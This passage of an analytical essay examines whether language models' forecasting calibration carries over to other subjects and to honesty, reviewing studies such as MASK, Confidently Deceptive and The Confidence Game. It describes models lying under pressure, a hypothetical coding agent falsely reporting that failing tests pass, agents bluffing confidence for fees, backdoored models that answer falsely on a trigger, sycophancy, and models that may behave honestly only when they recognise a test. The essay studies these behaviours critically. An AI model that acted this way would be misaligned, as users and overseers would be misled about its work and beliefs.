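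After OpenForecaster's training, the model did more than give every forecast the same lower confidence. In one of Chandak and colleagues' smaller runs, a model trained on 20,000 open-ended questions got 22.4% of a new set right. If it had stated 22.4% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.224², or about 0.050. Its actual score was 0.086, which is possible only if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The untrained model scored −0.009, but it may already have had some of this ability, hidden by overconfidence.

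Some of the published examples show the model simply becoming more cautious. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The original model named South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through training, its confidence in South Korea was 60%, and later it gave its answer only 30%. The correct answer was India, so the model was wrong each time, but its less confident answers were penalized less. In other examples its confidence rose. When asked who would lead the Tour de France after the eighth stage, it went from naming the wrong rider with 10% confidence to naming the right one with 60%. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples don't show which kind of change was more common.

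The main result outside forecasting is that calibration improved on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A general drop in confidence could have caused this if the original model was overconfident on all three.

Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence that judgment can transfer to new subjects. In subjects they hadn't been trained on, the models also got better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which can't be achieved by lowering every confidence by the same amount. The improvement was again smaller than in the subjects used for training.

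### Calibration without subject knowledge

A biology experiment seems to show the opposite. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. The model reads up to 16 experimental results and gives the probability that another experiment supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses in each area are true.

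Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than if they had answered 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the benchmark improved its discrimination and calibration.

The researchers then trained a version of this model on two of the areas and tested it on the third. Measured by Brier score, it kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. Igoe and colleagues decomposed the score and found that calibration had carried over to the new area but discrimination had not.

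If a forecaster's discrimination falls but its forecasts remain calibrated, the forecasts must have moved closer to the base rate. A model that kept assigning probabilities of 10% and 90% when it couldn't tell the hypotheses apart would be badly overconfident. So the trained model seems to have become less confident in an unfamiliar area, as an honest expert from another field should.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the model may have learned to answer about 50% when nothing looks familiar. Half the hypotheses in every area are true, so this habit would make it well calibrated in any of them. In an area where only 10% of hypotheses were true, the same habit would make its probabilities 40 points too high. A stricter test would use a new area with a different share of true hypotheses.

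This result is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues', because the two studies measure different kinds of discrimination. Igoe and colleagues test whether the model can tell which hypotheses are true, while Steyvers and colleagues test whether it can tell which of its own answers are right. Judging the hypotheses takes knowledge of genetics that practice with cancer drugs doesn't supply. But training may help the model report doubts about law or medicine that it already had some basis for, without teaching it any law or medicine.

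### Confidence probes in new subjects

If a model has a single internal signal that its answer is probably wrong, a probe trained to detect it on factual questions should also work on mathematical ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested this with five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The probes used the model's activations before it answered to predict whether the answer would be right.

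Kale trained some of these probes on whether each answer was correct. Others learned to match the estimates of another probe, which read the activations after the model had answered, when more information about the answer was available. These are the average ECEs after training on 500 examples:

| Tested on | Probe trained on correctness | Probe trained on after-answer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same dataset | 0.23 | 0.19 |
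| A different dataset in the same subject | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A different subject | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The probes lost some calibration on a new dataset and nearly all of it in a new subject. Kale selected the questions so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right. Always answering 50% would therefore have given an ECE of at most 0.15, far better than either probe's in a new subject. More training didn't help, since the probe trained on correctness had an ECE of 0.57 with 25 examples and 0.60 with 500.

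Kale's result is evidence against a universal, easily readable signal of error, but it is weaker evidence about whether the benefits of training a model carry over to new subjects. A probe fitted to a few hundred examples can fail in a new subject because the activations there look different, even if the model itself could adjust. The models that Steyvers and colleagues trained did improve in new subjects, so Kale's result doesn't rule out some carryover.

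### The form of the question

How far the improvement carries over also depends on how the model has to use its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to state their confidence as a percentage and to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task didn't reliably improve performance on the other, although a model that had become better at judging its own answers should improve at both. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains.

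Chandak and colleagues found a similar limit within forecasting. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on different kinds of question and measured the Brier score on open-ended forecasts, where higher is better:

| Training questions | Brier score on open-ended forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| 20,000 yes-or-no questions | 0.004 |
| 10,000 of each kind | 0.065 |
| 20,000 open-ended questions | 0.086 |

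Training on yes-or-no questions hardly helped with open-ended ones, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. These scores combine accuracy with calibration. The two sets of questions also came from different sources, so the difference in form may not be the only reason for the weak transfer. Still, if practice on one kind of forecast helps so little with another, it is surprising that forecasting practice helps with science exams.

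A likely explanation is that OpenForecaster learned to judge how likely its own short answers were to be right, and this skill carried over to subjects where it had to do the same thing. SimpleQA and the open-ended news questions both require a short answer and the probability that it is right. A yes-or-no forecast instead requires the probability of an event, and KalshiBench showed that models can confuse the two probabilities.

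The model's consistency also suggests that it didn't acquire a general understanding of probability. Chandak and colleagues ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks on forecasts for events up to 2028. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, but its detailed results average only 15% and 4%. The researchers' post about the model, *OpenForecaster*, also gives the smaller figures.

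The model improved most on simple logical rules. For example, violations of the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies fell by 67% on the first measure. But the training that improved the model's calibration on science questions also made it slightly worse at following another basic rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Its average violation rose from 0.043, the score for always giving 60% to both, to 0.063, the score for always giving 62% to both.

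The OpenForecaster training that improved calibration elsewhere consisted almost entirely of open-ended questions, while ForecastBench and the Polymarket test consist of yes-or-no questions. A model that does well on ForecastBench may never have practised rating its confidence in its own answers, so the OpenForecaster result may not apply to it.

### From a training effect to a forecasting score

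Even if training on forecasts reliably improved calibration on everything else, it wouldn't follow that a model with good forecasts is well calibrated elsewhere. Suppose two models have these ECEs, and that training on forecasts halves both scores for both models:

| Model | Forecasts: before → after | Tax law: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Y | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.07 |

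The training works perfectly in both cases. But both before and after training, model X is better calibrated than the other model on forecasts and worse on tax law. Someone who used forecasting scores to choose a model for tax law would choose the wrong one. A training experiment shows how a particular model changes, whereas a benchmark user compares models that have already been trained differently.

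The user also usually doesn't know how a model came to forecast well. Chandak and colleagues know that OpenForecaster's calibration improved because of a reward that changed its weights. Another system could reach the same score by using market prices or Platt scaling, without changing the model. A company might also later train OpenForecaster to please users in conversation, using a reward that ignores its stated confidence. The accuracy-only experiment suggests that this could undo the improvement, and the company wouldn't find out unless it tested the model's calibration again.

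## Whether calibrated confidence goes with honest assertion

A forecasting question gives a model no obvious reason to misstate its confidence, but ordinary use often does. For example, a company may instruct the model to persuade customers, or the model may have to admit that it failed at a task. A model could forecast well for years without facing either situation.

### A good forecaster that lies about its work

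Suppose a model has forecast 1,000 election results with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, about what sampling error alone would produce for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. A user asks it to fix a bug in a payroll program. The model edits the code and runs ten tests, two of which fail. It tells the user, "The bug is fixed and all tests pass." If a researcher separately asked for the probability that all ten tests passed, the model would answer 0%, because it has read the results.

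The model's election forecasts are calibrated and its 0% estimate is correct, but it has lied. The lie doesn't affect its calibration record because the message to the user contains no probability. Even if somebody counted ten such lies as claims made with 100% confidence, the expected calibration error over all 1,010 claims would be at most 0.04.

A model that falsely reports that its code works isn't always lying. If it never ran the tests, it might believe the code works. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are overconfident in their own answers, whether those answers are right or wrong, and traces most of the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The paper's remedy is to present the answer as the user's when asking the model how likely it is to be right. A model may therefore judge other people's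 code better than its own, and calibration on election forecasts wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Establishing the belief before applying pressure

To show that a model is lying, researchers have to find out what it believes before they give it a reason to say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a factual claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model an incentive to misstate it. The researchers also ask about the claim neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model then classifies each response by which side of the claim it takes.

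For the poverty claim, the possible results include these:

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | How MASK classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | A lie |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasion, not a lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Answers conflict | Either | No belief, so not a lie |

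The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lies. Among the models Ren and colleagues list, that share ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

The negative correlation may exaggerate how much honesty declines, because by this definition a model can't lie about a claim on which it has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 50 of 100 claims and lies about 30 of those 50, while a large model has beliefs on 90 and lies about 36. The large model gets the lower honesty score, 64% against 70%, although it contradicts 40% of its beliefs and the small model contradicts 60%. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in some of their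 analyses by counting only the claims on which a model has a belief. By either measure, greater accuracy didn't prevent lying.

Some of the prompts ask for text that could deceive a third party instead of the user. Arguably, a model that ghostwrites a misleading statement for a client is being dishonest but isn't lying to the client. Ren and colleagues did check whether models recognise their lies. After GPT-4o had answered, they removed the pressure and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 84% of the time.

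Newer models score much higher on MASK. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports the company publishes with its models), Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% in the original paper, though the test conditions may have differed. The digest also describes Mythos Preview as an improvement after a decline in the two 4.6 models, so honesty hasn't risen with every new model.

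Ren and colleagues suspect that such differences come from how companies fine-tune their models. Even a short instruction to be honest raised the scores of two small Llama models by 9 and 12 percentage points. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later, similar experiment in which neither size nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty. If honesty depends mainly on fine-tuning and instructions, a model's forecasting record is poor evidence of its honesty.

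### True ratings of false answers

MASK treats beliefs as all or nothing. A model that assigns a claim 55% probability and asserts it without qualification counts as honest, although it has overstated its confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports this kind of overstatement, with "a surprising number of cases" in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure".

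In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The questions came from MASK and DeceptionBench, another set of situations with conflicting motives. A separate model read the reasoning and flagged deceptive answers. The main comparison used two open models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with prompts that didn't ask for false answers.

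For flagged answers, the average defence rating was higher than the average truth rating in all eight comparisons, while for the other answers it was always lower. When shown their answers in a new conversation without the original instructions, the models gave the flagged answers average probabilities of 16% to 56%, compared with 77% to 81% for the rest.

A model can deceive a user with an answer and still give that answer a sensible probability when asked. If it tells ten lies and rates each as 5% likely to be true, its expected calibration error (ECE) on those ten answers is only 0.05.

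These ratings could help catch deception. Low truth ratings separated flagged answers from unflagged ones with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. But the ratings are self-reports, and training can make them unreliable. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true.

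The defence rating matters because users respond to what it measures. When annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating.

### When confidence earns a fee

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tell an AI agent its chance of succeeding at each task, so they don't have to find out what it believes. The agent reports either high or low confidence to a user, who can do the task herself or pay the agent to try it. The agent earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, but failures may make her trust it less. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about whether the agent would have succeeded.

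The researchers prove that consistent honesty is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

A language model then played the agent's role. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. In the situations where the theory predicts constant bluffing, it bluffed 72% of the time. It may have held back because it underestimated the payoff from bluffing, rather than out of honesty. It expected the user to accept a high report only about 68% of the time, when in fact she always would have, and its choices nearly always maximised the payoff it expected.

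Bluffing damages discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 20% chance. If an agent claims high confidence on all the easy tasks and 28 of the hard ones, about 65% of those 78 tasks succeed. A user who knows this can read "high" as 65%, but she still can't tell which 28 of the 78 are hard. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a trusting user would lose 68% of the potential gains from delegation because of the model's bluffs. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss.

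A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model had to estimate its own chance of being right:

| Measure | Asked directly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

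Someone who tested this model only by asking it directly would have seen half of its overconfidence.

The study covers only one model, and that model might be more honest with a real customer if it treated the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed, like poker. But companies do deploy models to sell things and keep users engaged. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents in eight domains and found that models differed substantially in how readily they deceived customers when they had an incentive. This tendency was distinct from how well they could deceive when told to.

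### Users who want agreement

A user's opinion can influence a model's stated probabilities. *BASIL* (2025) compares the probability a model states for an outcome when the prompt gives no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the user's own. The third-party condition matters because another person's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at 40%, but raises it to 45% if a stranger expects one and to 55% if the user does. Unless the user is better informed than the stranger, the extra 10 points are flattery. The paper finds that, overall, models moved further towards the user's belief than towards a third party's.

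Current models give way to users on some claims more than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight of them in four-turn conversations on 200 items, under 13 kinds of pressure. All eight almost always stood by well-established facts. They gave in more often when the user's claim was harder to check, and on puzzles they adopted more wrong answers when refuting them took more clues. The user's tactics made little difference. Repeating the claim led models to adopt it 15% of the time, slightly more often than fallacies or emotional appeals did.

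Nobody can yet check a claim about next year, so a model that wouldn't misstate last year's poverty rate might still raise its estimate of a start-up's chances when a hopeful founder asks. Standard forecasting benchmarks wouldn't detect this, because their questions don't come from people hoping for a particular answer.

There seems to be no published study that measures forecasting calibration and honesty under pressure in the same models. Researchers could ask many models the same open forecasting questions in three ways: with no opinion attached, with a stranger's opinion, and with the same opinion from a user who has money at stake. The answers given with no opinion attached would give the calibration score, and the difference between the other two sets would measure flattery. If the best-calibrated models showed the least flattery, even among models of similar capability, a forecasting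 score would be some evidence of honesty.

### Calibrated percentages and confident prose

Models can also state a probability sincerely and mislead with the words around it. Suppose a model writes, "The dockworkers will walk out in March, so shippers should reroute now," and adds at the end that the probability is 60%. The 60% may be perfectly calibrated, but a reader who takes the sentence to mean 95% has still received a claim 35 points too strong. As *The Polite Liar* (2025) puts it, "calibration metrics evaluate probability distributions, not speech acts."

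One possible explanation is that models can't translate probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this by giving nine models sets of 100 risk estimates, such as the chance of a flood or of cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. A model got a high calibration score if its phrases rose in the same order as the numbers and it used all seven.

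GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases were typically within 8 percentage points of their meanings in published guidelines. It scored 0.37 for uncertainty, and the other models scored lower. Supplying the correct summary figures didn't help, so the researchers conclude that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

However, the uncertainty score may be too strict. Even in the most uncertain sets, the estimates were typically within about 7 percentage points of their average, so a model that never called them "completely uncertain" was arguably right. But the score penalises unused phrases. With the logarithmic version of the penalty, a model that used only two of the seven phrases could score at most log 2 / log 7, or 0.36, even if it put them in perfect order. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates.

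The likelihood result shows that at least one strong model can match words to a probability when given the probability and a list of phrases. It doesn't show that the model words its own forecasts as carefully in ordinary answers. If the model is less careful there, the reason is probably habit or training rather than inability.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* that recalibrating a model's numerical forecasts doesn't change the wording of its answers. If Platt scaling lowers a forecast from 80% to 60%, the sentence "The dockworkers will walk out" stays the same. Their system estimates how confident an answer would sound to a reader, recalibrates that estimate, finds hedging phrases that match it, and has a model rewrite the answer. This improved calibration by up to 58% on question types like those used to fit the system. A company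 that recalibrates its forecasts without rewriting the answers can have excellent scores and a chatbot that sounds too sure.

The opposite can happen too, when a model reports the facts correctly but slants the tone, for example by stating a null result accurately and calling it "promising". *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting factual errors and slanted tone separately when models report statistical results.

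### Abstaining instead of inventing

There is still a good argument that calibration helps with honesty. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models invent answers partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score.

A test can discourage this by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance c of being right, the expected score is

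c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. But it has to know that its chance is 60%. An overconfident model that puts the chance at 80% expects to gain 0.2 points, so it answers and loses 0.6. Good calibration therefore makes it possible to abstain at the right times.

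Rewarding accurate probabilities also penalizes bluffing, and it can strongly encourage a model to abstain, as it did when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone.

The reward has to be for accurate probabilities, though, not just for low calibration error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the other usual calibration measures, like the ECE, score constant base-rate forecasts at least as well as the true probabilities, whatever the outcomes. Training a model on one of those measures would give it an incentive to withhold information it has about individual questions.

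A proper scoring rule can also lose out to other incentives. Suppose a model that believes q and reports p gets the usual Brier penalty, plus a bonus for sounding sure because human raters like assured answers:

reward = −(p − q)² + a × p

where a is the strength of the raters' preference. The best report is then p = q + a/2, up to a maximum of 100%. If a is 0.2, a model that believes 60% does best by saying 70%. On forecasting questions, where no rater is involved, a is zero and the same model does best by saying 60%. It could be perfectly calibrated on every forecasting benchmark and overstate its confidence by 10 points in conversation.

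Knowing when to abstain doesn't prevent lies either. A model that invents a court case may do so because it doesn't know a real one, and better calibration could stop it. The lies in MASK are about facts that the model gets consistently right or consistently wrong without pressure, so they don't come from a gap in its knowledge. The coding assistant that read the failed tests needs to report that two tests failed, not that it doesn't know.

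Even with invented answers, a model that knows more isn't necessarily better at abstaining when it doesn't know. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invents factual claims slightly more often. For example, if Opus 4.8 answered 80 of 100 questions and got 70 right, while Opus 5 answered 90 and got 75 right, Opus 5 would have five more right answers and five more wrong ones. Newer models don't always invent more, since Anthropic describes both hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

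### Whether models behave the same outside tests

Recognising a forecasting test does little to help a model score well, because the outcome is still unknown. Recognising an honesty test helps much more, because the model can raise its score by being honest during the test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the prompts in an honesty benchmark and is always honest on those, but is honest only 75% of the time otherwise. It would score 95% on the benchmark but be honest only 75% of the time with users whose prompts never look like tests.

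Ren and colleagues tried to make their prompts realistic for this reason. They avoided names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which could reveal that nobody would be deceived. But newer models may notice subtler signs. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's newsletter post about that model's system card, reports that Anthropic saw Opus 4.8 mention being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, though Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. Counting mentions of testing also misses any model that recognises a test without saying so.

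None of this shows that recent Claude models score highly on MASK because they recognise the evaluation. Checking that would take evidence from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of an evaluation. Coding work is a good place to start, because logs record whether software tests passed. A company could compare those logs with its model's reports to users and count how often a failure was reported as a success.
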